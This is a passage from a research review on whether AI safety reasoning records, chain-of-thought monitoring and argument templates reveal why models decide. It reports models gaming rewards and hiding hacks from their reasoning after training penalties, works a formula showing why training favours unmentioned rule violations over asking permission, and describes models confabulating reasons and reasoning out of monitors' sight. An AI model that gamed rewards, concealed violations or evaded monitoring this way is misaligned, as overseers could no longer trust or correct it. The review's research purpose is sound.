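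SafetyAnalyst reduces this danger by using separate models for harms and benefits, both trained to imitate trees rather than to reach particular verdicts. The argumentative models have less protection because, as *MArgE* (2025) points out, the original version has the same model write the arguments and rate them. In *ART* (2026), a judge model instead compares a supporting argument with an attacking one and decides which is stronger. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares ways of producing the ratings, since the verdict depends directly on them. An independent judge makes it harder to bend the ratings towards a verdict, but it can still miss the same things as the model that wrote the arguments.

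Software can check only part of such a record. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 164 pages of legal briefs into a graph of 40 arguments with 92 links, and then write a program to verify it. The program confirmed that every link connected two existing arguments. It also reported that the order of the briefs was consistent, but the printed code for that check compares nothing and always passes. Claude wrote that an expert would have to judge the legal accuracy.

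A calculation can also check the model's own verdict. In *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, Galitsky has a model translate medical knowledge and a patient's case into a defeasible logic program, a set of rules in which some always hold and others hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. One rule might lead to a diagnosis of gout if the patient has uneven joint inflammation and high uric acid, while a stronger rule might lead to immune arthritis instead if the patient has a fever. A solver works out which diagnosis holds after any overrides, and the system flags the model's answer if it differs.

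In each of three test sets, half the answers had contradictory details added. The basic version of this check raised GPT-5's F1 for spotting the bad answers from 0.49–0.61 to 0.68–0.77, but flagging every answer would have scored 0.67. Fewer than 1% of the original answers were bad, so in ordinary use false alarms could easily outnumber real errors.

The calculation can be right when the model's own answer is wrong. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write their reasoning as a graph of operations that a program could run. In one test they changed the meaning of plus, minus, times and divide in familiar school maths problems. Running the graphs written by one model, Qwen3-4B, gave the right answer 44% of the time. The model's own stated answers were right 0.2% of the time, and 42% of them matched the answers to the original problems,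 which it had apparently memorised. On competition maths, however, running the graphs was much less accurate than ordinary free-form reasoning, averaging 19% compared with 61% across four models.

A developer could have the assistant give its own verdict on a safety question, calculate a second verdict from the recorded ratings, and have a person review any case where the two differ. This would catch an assistant that lists serious harms and then helps anyway. Because it would miss ratings that were already biased towards the assistant's verdict, the ratings should come from a model that has not seen that verdict.

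## What happens when models are rewarded for their stated reasons?

Training is the most effective known way to make a model use a template. In and colleagues achieved little by prompting alone, whereas imitating examples was enough to raise the share of correctly formatted plans from 0% to 97.9% for AuditPlan's 1.5-billion-parameter model. But a model in training learns to produce whatever earns a high score. If the score depends on its written reasons, the model may learn to reason better, or only to write what the grader scores highly. A reviewer who reads the records can't easily tell which has happened.

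### Google's accidental penalty

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, so developers may be tempted to penalise them for what they write there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

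Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

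If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the hacking-related words would have seen a 61% drop and might have thought that training had solved most of the problem.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) explains the incentive. Let b be the reward for finishing a task by breaking a safety rule, c the reward for respecting the rule, q the chance that a monitor detects the violation, and F the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

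b − qF > c

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task without permission and 0.4 for stopping to ask, but loses 2 points if a monitor catches it acting without permission. The monitor catches 80% of violations when the agent's reasoning admits them and 20% when it doesn't. On average, an admitted violation earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and an unmentioned one earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Training would therefore favour unmentioned violations over both admitted ones and asking. Asking would become the better choice if the monitor caught more than 30% of unmentioned violations, but according to the paper, further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor.

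OpenAI accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, then investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less informative.

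Anthropic has had similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the effects could spread if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model. Misleading reasoning might also lead a developer to wrongly conclude that bad behaviour was unintentional.

### What does the reward check?

A reward for written reasons can check several different things, and they don't all carry the risk that Google's accident exposed.

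| What the reward checks | Example | Easy way to score well without deciding better |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | Every field is present and readable. | Fill the fields with anything. |
| Truth of the labels | The label "jailbreak" matches the known type of prompt. | Guess the type from surface wording. |
| Agreement with the reply | A plan to refuse leads to a refusal. | Change the plan to suit the reply. |
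| How acceptable the reasons sound | A person or another model approves of them. | Leave out whatever the judge dislikes. |

Rewarding a model for completing the template is fairly harmless, because hiding its reasons earns no extra reward when software only checks for missing fields. It also achieves little by itself.

Rewarding true labels is more useful because, if a developer knows that a prompt is a jailbreak, the model can't earn the reward by describing the prompt more persuasively. AuditPlan's gated reward made the records more accurate as well as tidier. With it, the 3-billion-parameter model chose the right threat label 72% of the time, compared with 56% after imitation alone and 58% when Jampani and colleagues added up the scores.

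Rewarding agreement between a model's written record and its reply is riskier because the model can achieve it by changing either one. An assistant that has written "refuse" can refuse, or an assistant that is inclined to help can write "answer" from the start. When Somov and colleagues trained a model to follow edited records, its consistency on one task rose sharply, but its decisions followed the edits no more often than before.

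Rewarding a model for reasons that sound acceptable is riskiest. The judge can penalise only what the model writes, so the model can score better by acting on an incriminating reason without stating it. Google's penalty worked this way. Selecting training examples by how good their reasoning looks, as deliberative alignment does before its reinforcement learning stage, could create the same pressure in a milder form.

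AuditPlan mostly avoids this last kind of reward, because its gate compares the labels with known answers instead of judging how the plan sounds. A judge model also helps score safety, but Jampani and colleagues show it only the reply, not the plan. The gate is more lenient towards harmful replies that are falsely labelled "benign", but a developer could fix this by giving every harmful reply the same heavy penalty.

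AuditPlan's approach would be hard to extend to a fuller template with objections and replies, because these, unlike its threat labels, have no known answers. To reward a good objection, the developer would normally need a judge to say whether it sounds good, so the fields that turn a record into an argument are the hardest to reward safely.

A developer could create answer keys for some of these fields by building test cases around a known exception. For instance, a nurse might ask an assistant how to hide a resident's medicine in food, when the care plan contains a doctor's approval. Software or a person could then check whether the objection field mentions the approval, regardless of how well the model writes. This would cover only exceptions somebody had thought of, but it would reward the model for finding a fact rather than pleasing a judge.

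### Is it enough to leave the reasoning alone?

The simplest precaution is not to score the model's reasoning. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned that readable reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

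But a reward for the reply alone can also make the reasoning misleading. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on three tasks, one copy of each model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a flawed reward. Neither reward depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured replies that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two answers that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, a coding task, the flawed reward went only to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

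By the end of training, the copies that received the flawed reward were hacking it 87% of the time on average, while the other copies produced the same kind of output 5% of the time. A second model, which read the instructions and the reasoning but not the reply, flagged 18% of the hacks. Some models reasoned about how to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times the limit.

Yan and Hewitt also measured how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on:

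score = share of flawed-reward outputs flagged × share of correct-reward outputs cleared

A monitor that flagged half of all outputs at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average score was 0.17, because the monitor missed many of the models that had learned to hack.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mainly reason about what the prompt mentions, while the reward changes what they do. The same could happen to an assistant that earns higher scores when users are pleased. It might discuss the safety policy correctly in its reasoning but help with dubious requests more often. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because its flawed rewards directly contradicted the instructions or people's preferences. Writing too many words also takes no calculation, and Dhoot and colleagues found that models hide simple influences much more often than ones they have to work out.

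Describing the reward in the prompt didn't stop the hacking, but it made it considerably easier to find. Yan and Hewitt had a language model look at outputs with high and low rewards and guess what the reward favoured, then added the best guess to the prompts during training. This raised the two monitoring scores by 0.24 and 0.42 on average, and the trained model's reasoning began to include statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The developer doesn't need to know about the flaw in the reward beforehand to use this method.

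Even when the reward is correct, a model can get better at a task without relying much on the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found no significant link between how much training improved a model's accuracy and how much more its answers came to depend on its reasoning. On tasks where the written reasoning mattered little, models trained without any reasoning ended up within about 5 percentage points, on average, of those trained with it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* argues that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning. In motivated reasoning, a model starts from a convenient conclusion and looks for support.

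Training directly on a model's reasoning can also help, if the training has a suitable aim. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that made models' reasoning more useful for predicting their behaviour, including in models whose reasoning had become less informative under pressure from a monitor. The method uses no monitor feedback and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. This fits the evidence from Google's accident, where penalising a model for what it admitted caused the harm.

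### A separate declared record

Developers could instead have the model reason first in a working text that no grader sees, then complete the template as a separate output, the declared record, before replying to the user. They could then train the model to fill in the template properly without directly rewarding it for hiding anything in the working text.

OpenAI has tested a related idea, which it calls confessions. As VentureBeat explains in *The truth serum for AI*, the model answers the user and then writes a structured report in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses how well it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties or judgment calls. A confession is thus a kind of template, though it covers the model's own conduct rather than whether a request is harmful.

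The model's reward for the confession depends only on honesty and doesn't affect its reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers argue that models are less likely to hack this reward than the usual one, which combines correctness, style and much else. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they compare a confession to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating. In the formula above, admitting a violation would no longer increase the expected penalty. The researchers hypothesize that this will teach models to be as honest as possible, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept.

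A safety record can't copy this arrangement exactly, because the confession comes after the answer and a safety record should come before it. An honest entry can then reduce the model's reward. If the assistant records a serious risk of overdose and the developer rewards agreement between record and reply, the assistant has to refuse and may lose its reward for being helpful, so it would gain by understating the risk. A developer could ask for a record before the reply and a confession after it, with no penalty for admitting that the record was wrong.

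A declared record can also differ from the working text. Suppose the son who wants to hide sleeping medicine in his mother's tea sends his request to an assistant trained to please users. The working text might read, "He hasn't mentioned a doctor, but he will be happier if I help, so I'll assume one approved." The declared record might list "A doctor approved this" as a fact. A reviewer with only the request and the record would see that the approval was unsupported, but would need the working text to see why the assistant had invented it.

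Developers therefore need to keep the working text and compare it with the record. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* makes a similar comparison for long conversations, labeling the reasoning and the output of each turn separately as safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations. This can reveal a model that adopts an unsafe position early and keeps defending it, even if its refusal rate in the final turn looks normal. A reviewer would compare a declared record with both the reasoning and the reply, because the record might match the reply and still contradict the reasoning.

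But penalising the model whenever its working text contradicts its record would again reward it for keeping awkward reasons out of the working text. It would be safer for the developer to use these mismatches to find faults in the training data or the reward, and to leave them out of the model's score.

The separation is also imperfect because training on a model's output changes its reasoning too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes this effect, which Marks and colleagues call feedback spillover. It happens partly because the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both texts, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. The contents of the output and the reasoning are also correlated, so penalising a subject in the output makes it rarer in the reasoning. A judge who penalised a declared record for mentioning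 cheating could therefore make the model stop mentioning it in its working text, while the cheating continued. Keeping the working text unscored gives the most protection if the developer also rewards the declared record for true statements rather than for sounding acceptable.

### Reasoning without visible text

All of this assumes that the working text contains the reasoning that matters, and that assumption is becoming less safe. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the AI Security Institute's warning, found that some of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student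 about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester tells them to. This is still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words, and the institute has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, improves a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

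Control over reasoning may not always lead to concealment. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) distinguishes adding required content to reasoning from suppressing content, and notes that researchers have not settled whether more control makes models harder to monitor. Filling in a template adds content, so a model that does it well is not necessarily good at hiding things. But the paper also cites a study in which the ability to start sentences with prescribed words, which is similar to filling in a template, predicted which models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring.

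*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training models to adopt apparently harmless personas also made them harder to monitor, without any training in concealment. Although the experiment concerned personas and not templates, the result is a reason to put a template in a separate declared record instead of training the model to use it throughout its working text, as AltTrain does.

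Despite these changes, a reviewer can still check a recorded claim such as "A doctor approved this" against the conversation, however the assistant reached its decision. But the record becomes weaker evidence of why the model decided as it did, because the model can make more decisions without writing anything down. Written reasoning has so far been most informative about hard cases, but it may stop revealing much about these too as models learn to handle more of them internally. A developer who has shown that one model's decisions depend on its records would need to repeat the test for the next model.

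## Can models defend their stated reasons under questioning?

A reviewer who can't tell how a model reached a decision can still ask it to defend the reasons it gave. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) builds such a test from Walton's argumentation schemes. A second model asks the critical questions, so the argument and the objections to it don't come from the same model. The test needs no answer key because it scores how well a model defends whatever verdict it reaches.

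### The four phases

The test uses 200 dilemmas from MoralChoice, a survey for language models created by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They wrote 100 ambiguous dilemmas by hand, had a language model generate many more, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent ones. In one dilemma, your best friend at work has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work and refuses to admit it to your boss. The survey offers two actions, telling the colleague or keeping quiet, but Henselmans and colleagues left out the options so that models could answer freely. With invented replies, the four phases would go like this:

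1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it shows the user. Suppose it decides to tell the colleague, because fairness to her matters more than sparing a friend.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picks the most prominent scheme from a list of thirteen, or from about 45 others if none fits. Here it would probably choose value-based practical reasoning. It then adapts the scheme's critical questions to the case without adding any facts. For example, the question of whether the action damages another value becomes "Would telling your colleague betray your friend's trust?"
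3. The model answers each question. It might reply, "Yes, but my friend has refused to put this right, and my colleague can't contest something she doesn't know about."
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the answers.

The last three phases run twice, once on the reasoning and once on the justification.

The scoring uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's three conditions for a cogent argument. The table shows how an answer about the promotion could fail each one.

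| Condition | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | It is reasonable to believe the premises. | "My friend has already confessed to the boss." |
| Relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion. | "Promotions are stressful for everyone." |
| Good grounds | The premises together give enough reason for the conclusion. | "Honesty is important." |

An answer that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, because irrelevant premises can't provide good grounds. But true and relevant premises can still be insufficient. The answer in the last row, for example, doesn't explain why honesty outweighs loyalty in this case.

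Each judge scores every condition as 0 (not met), 0.5 (partly met) or 1 (fully met). It then applies similar conditions to the defence as a whole, but the third becomes sufficiency, meaning whether the defence deals adequately with all the questions. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these. The judges also score commitment stability, or whether the model keeps to its position, but this doesn't count towards failure.

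### Which defences failed?

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models and obtained 6,778 scored defences, counting each judge's scores separately.

| Model | Average score | Defences that failed | Commitment stability | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | 0.90 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 0.91 | 78.5% |
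| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Seven of the models had a combined failure rate of about 8%. Claude and Llama each failed about half the time, and together they produced two thirds of all the failures. Llama's result is partly a formatting problem. It often left out the marker separating its answer from its reasoning, so the software treated its whole first reply as reasoning.

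Nearly all the failures were due to weak grounds or insufficiency. Answers were almost always relevant, and the judges seldom found their claims unacceptable. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but they used words such as "might", "perhaps" and "could" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in other defences. A model asked about the friend's trust might answer, "It could, and perhaps telling her isn't right in every case." Only 2.1% of defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

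The failure rate is a poor way to choose between models. Claude has the same average score as DeepSeek but failed almost 13 times as often. The judges found Claude's individual claims much more acceptable than DeepSeek's (about 0.95 compared with 0.77), but in half of Claude's defences they decided that the answers as a whole did not support the verdict well enough. A developer who went by failures alone would reject Claude, even though it made fewer doubtful claims.

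### How far can the judges be trusted?

The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and a person settled the other 352. But most defences passed, so two judges who each failed 18% of them at random would agree about 70% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.65. Agreement was lowest for Claude and Llama, the two models with the most failures, where the judges disagreed in 29% and 30% of cases, for a kappa of about 0.4. The kappa estimates assume that both judges failed defences at the final rate.

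Claude also judged its own defences. Henselmans and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did, so self-judging probably doesn't explain the high failure rate. But the judges agreed less on which defences failed than on how often Claude failed, and a reviewer dealing with a single case needs to know whether that particular defence failed.

Agreement between two models also doesn't show that people would agree with them. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges then rated how thoroughly it had carried out each step of the legal test. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But each model's ratings correlated only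 weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The students' scores were mostly near the top of the scale and usually within a point of each other, which lowers both their corrected agreement and the models' correlation with their average. Even so, the models seem to share a standard that differs from the students'. In the study of moral dilemmas, a person reviewed only the cases where the two judges disagreed, so any mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed.

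### Reasoning and justification compared

Henselmans and colleagues found that the models' polished justifications were harder to defend than the rougher reasoning behind them. The reasoning scored higher by 0.035 on acceptability and 0.027 on grounds, averaged over eight models. GPT-5.4's reasoning is encrypted, so they could score only its justifications. The gaps are small, since moving 6 answers in every 100 up by one mark would raise the average by 0.03. According to the abstract, reasoning did better on every model and every condition, but the detailed scores include exceptions. For instance, Claude's justifications scored slightly higher than its reasoning on acceptability.

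The researchers suggest that models list difficulties and trade-offs more openly when they reason than when they address a user. The test may also have favored reasoning, because a model defending its reasoning could also see its justification, while a model defending its justification could not see its reasoning. Most models' reasoning was also 1.5 to 5 times as long as their justification, which gave the judges more to find. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since GLM had the largest difference in length but one of the smallest advantages. The researchers did not test whether seeing the extra text helped, which would require giving models the same text in both conditions.

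### Do models switch arguments for the user?

Each of the eight models justified its verdict under a different scheme from the one in its reasoning in at least one in five dilemmas. Value-based practical reasoning, the most common scheme, accounted for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications, while argument from consequences rose from 8% to 16%. In the promotion dilemma, a model might reason that fairness matters more than loyalty, then tell the user that the colleague would miss her next promotion because of silence. Henselmans and colleagues call this shift rhetorical recoding, and think consequences are easier to defend in a short text.

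A reviewer who read only the justification would ask how likely the colleague is to lose out and might never ask why fairness should outweigh loyalty.

Some of the apparent switches may come from inconsistent labelling. Claude alone assigned the schemes, and the paper reports no repeat labelling or second judge for this phase. If Claude gave two wordings of the same argument the same label only 80% of the time, it would find a switch in 20% of cases even if no model ever changed its argument. Such mistakes are likely, because many moral arguments fit more than one scheme.

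By a rough estimate from the published figures, the two labels would match about half the time by chance, because one scheme is so common. They matched 72% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. The trained annotators in the Clinton–Trump study reached a kappa of 0.72 when they labelled the same text. Some of the switching is real if Claude labels as reliably as they did, but labelling errors could account for most of it if Claude is much less reliable. To find out, the researchers could have Claude label paraphrases of the same reasoning and subtract the rate at which those labels change from the rate they observed.

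A systematic bias could explain why argument from consequences doubled. Long reasoning has room for values as well as consequences, which fits the value-based scheme, while a short justification may mention only the consequences. Random errors would not explain the doubling, since they should affect both texts about equally.

The comparison is also less direct for some models. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" is a summary supplied by the provider, so summarizing may have introduced a switch. The formatting problem affects Llama's figure. The most reliable evidence comes from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, which switched in 21% to 23% of dilemmas. Claude's rate was much higher, at 37.5%, but that may be due more to the summaries than to the model.

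*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) found a shift in the same direction with a different classifier. The study gave models 640 trolley problems, in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. About 53% of the reasons models gave before deciding concerned consequences, compared with 62% of those they gave afterwards. The rest concerned duty or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the reasons, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well (F1 of 0.82). But the two sets of reasons came from separate runs, and models that reasoned first chose to save the larger group more often, so some of the difference may reflect different decisions.

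### What does a good defence show?

A good defence is evidence that an argument has no contradictions or false premises that the questions would expose and the judges would notice. This is useful for safety judgments. For example, an assistant that invented a doctor's approval to help the son hide medicine in his mother's tea would have no evidence to offer when asked whether the stated circumstances are true, so its defence should fail on acceptability. Henselmans and colleagues propose using their test as a minimal filter for such flaws.

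Defending a verdict well under questioning doesn't show that the verdict is right. The test is designed so that a model that tells the colleague and a model that keeps quiet can both score well. That suits dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, but a developer also needs to know when an assistant has skilfully defended a harmful decision. In the court cases, Raina and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the thoroughness of the reasoning and the correctness of the predicted ruling. Correct predictions averaged 4.27 out of 5 for thoroughness, and wrong ones averaged 4.20. The study could have missed a modest link, because only 60 analyses were rated and always predicting a violation would have been right 77% of the time.

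One of these cases, about printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey, shows that an argument can have every required part and still leave out the deciding reason. GPT-5.4 went through the steps of the legal test but missed the practical problem that persuaded the court: prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. Critical questions would help here only if one of them led the model to consider the staff.

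A good defence also doesn't show that the stated reasons caused the decision, because models can defend choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one and asked why. Nine models almost always noticed, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 preferred one reply because that reply steered the conversation towards a solution. When told it had picked the other reply, it praised that one for staying focused and called its real choice a confusing tangent. The study's 50 human participants failed to notice 91% of such swaps.

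In many of these cases, the models noticed only because they could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu had them give only a choice at first, the share of false claims DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 52%. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar result for choices made by random sampling. When models were shown the sampled choice, they gave reasons that fitted it but could not have produced it.

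A developer could measure how much a defence reveals about a model's reasons by also having the model defend the opposite verdict. If it defends giving the son a dose as well as it defends refusing, a high score is weak evidence of why it refused. There is some reason to expect a difference, since work cited by Henselmans and colleagues found that models argue less persuasively for an assigned position that they know to be incorrect.

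Models that defend a verdict well also don't necessarily stick to it in the next case. Henselmans and colleagues report that the same models failed coherence tests in a companion study of agents' moral decisions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models give sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflect much cruder moral reasoning.

### When should a model give way?

Suppose the judge asks whether there is another way to get the colleague her credit, and the model replies, "Yes. I should first warn my friend that I'll tell her by Friday unless he does." This may be a better decision than the original, but it narrows the claim the model was supposed to defend, which tends to lower the model's score. Henselmans and colleagues accept that conceding can be a virtue. Following Walton and Erik Krabbe, they say that a discussion is pointless if one side keeps evading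 commitment or never retracts anything. Their scores reflect whether a model has qualified its position, but not whether it had good reason to. They tried to distinguish justified qualifications from unjustified ones by searching the defences for phrases such as "you're right", but 97% of the defences contained none.

The problem would get worse if a developer used the scores in training. Rewarding stability would teach a model to defend its mistakes, which models may already tend to do. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was reluctant to change an answer when it could see that the answer was its own, but not when it was told that another model had written the same answer. Rewarding concessions would be no safer. When Wu correctly told models what they had chosen but pressed them to change, the typical model gave in 91% of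 the time. Instructions can also determine the outcome. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the prompt gives consensus the same importance as the correct answer, so a change of verdict there may only show that a model followed instructions.

Research on legal decisions suggests a better measure. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a good judge must be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the more skilful advocate. They take 15 cases on which appeal judges disagreed and vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the facts the same. A safety tester could do likewise with objections whose merit is clear:

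discrimination = share of sound objections accepted − share of unsound objections accepted

Suppose the assistant has refused the son's request. A sound objection would be a doctor's written approval with a dose, and an unsound one would be "I'm her son, so I know what's best." An assistant that accepts 80% of the sound objections and 10% of the unsound ones scores 70 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. An assistant that accepts every objection or none scores zero.

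Henselmans and colleagues would instead put the model in a realistic role, where the people affected by its decision can accept or reject its concessions. That would work in the promotion case if the friend and the colleague both took part. In many safety judgments, though, the person at risk isn't in the conversation. The son would accept a concession that endangers his mother, so someone else would have to speak for her.

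## Does a fixed argument form help human reviewers find errors?

Judge models can check a record, but a person may still have to decide whether it is sound, for instance when two models give different verdicts. Several experiments have tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning affects how well people find mistakes in it. They mostly use school maths, because researchers can plant an error at a known step and see whether people find it.

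### Reading the same reasoning in different layouts

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions each, nine of which contained an error. Each student saw one of four layouts: ordinary text, text that appears one step at a time, simplified code, or a graph whose arrows connect each quantity to the results that depend on it. The last three layouts also put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

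| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were more accurate on both measures with each of the three newer layouts than with ordinary text. The differences in time could be due to chance, as could the differences among the newer layouts in how many solutions they judged correctly.

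A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than the average for any layout. The scores for locating the faulty step are stronger evidence, because calling a solution wrong doesn't identify the faulty step. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The paper also reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake, although its separate comparisons between layouts differ.

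Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with an error planted in some of it.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
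| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People did best with plain steps on both measures of error-finding, and were worst at locating errors in the template. The samples are small. Each person judged each format once in this part of the study, so the percentages imply that 21 of 22 people located the error in plain steps and 12 of 23 in the template. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The false alarm rates are much less certain, since 20.8% is 5 of 24 people.

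The comparison is also slightly uneven. In one of the three problem sets, the one testing factual knowledge, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the template and the series of smaller problems. Those errors may have been harder to find, but people still located 90.5% of the errors in the smaller problems, so this probably doesn't explain the template's low score. A more likely reason is that the template format shows a general method before applying it, which gives the reader two things to compare. A safety template with completed fields would avoid that, but it could have the same problem if its fields repeated one another.

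### Do labels make people feel more capable than they are?

Schröppel (2026) tested a format closer to an argument template in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model labelled the parts of each step as a goal, a premise or a partial result, and readers could click on a part to see which earlier parts it relied on. In an online experiment, 37 people checked four maths solutions in this format and 43 checked four in ordinary text. Two of the four solutions were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

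| Measure | Labelled steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

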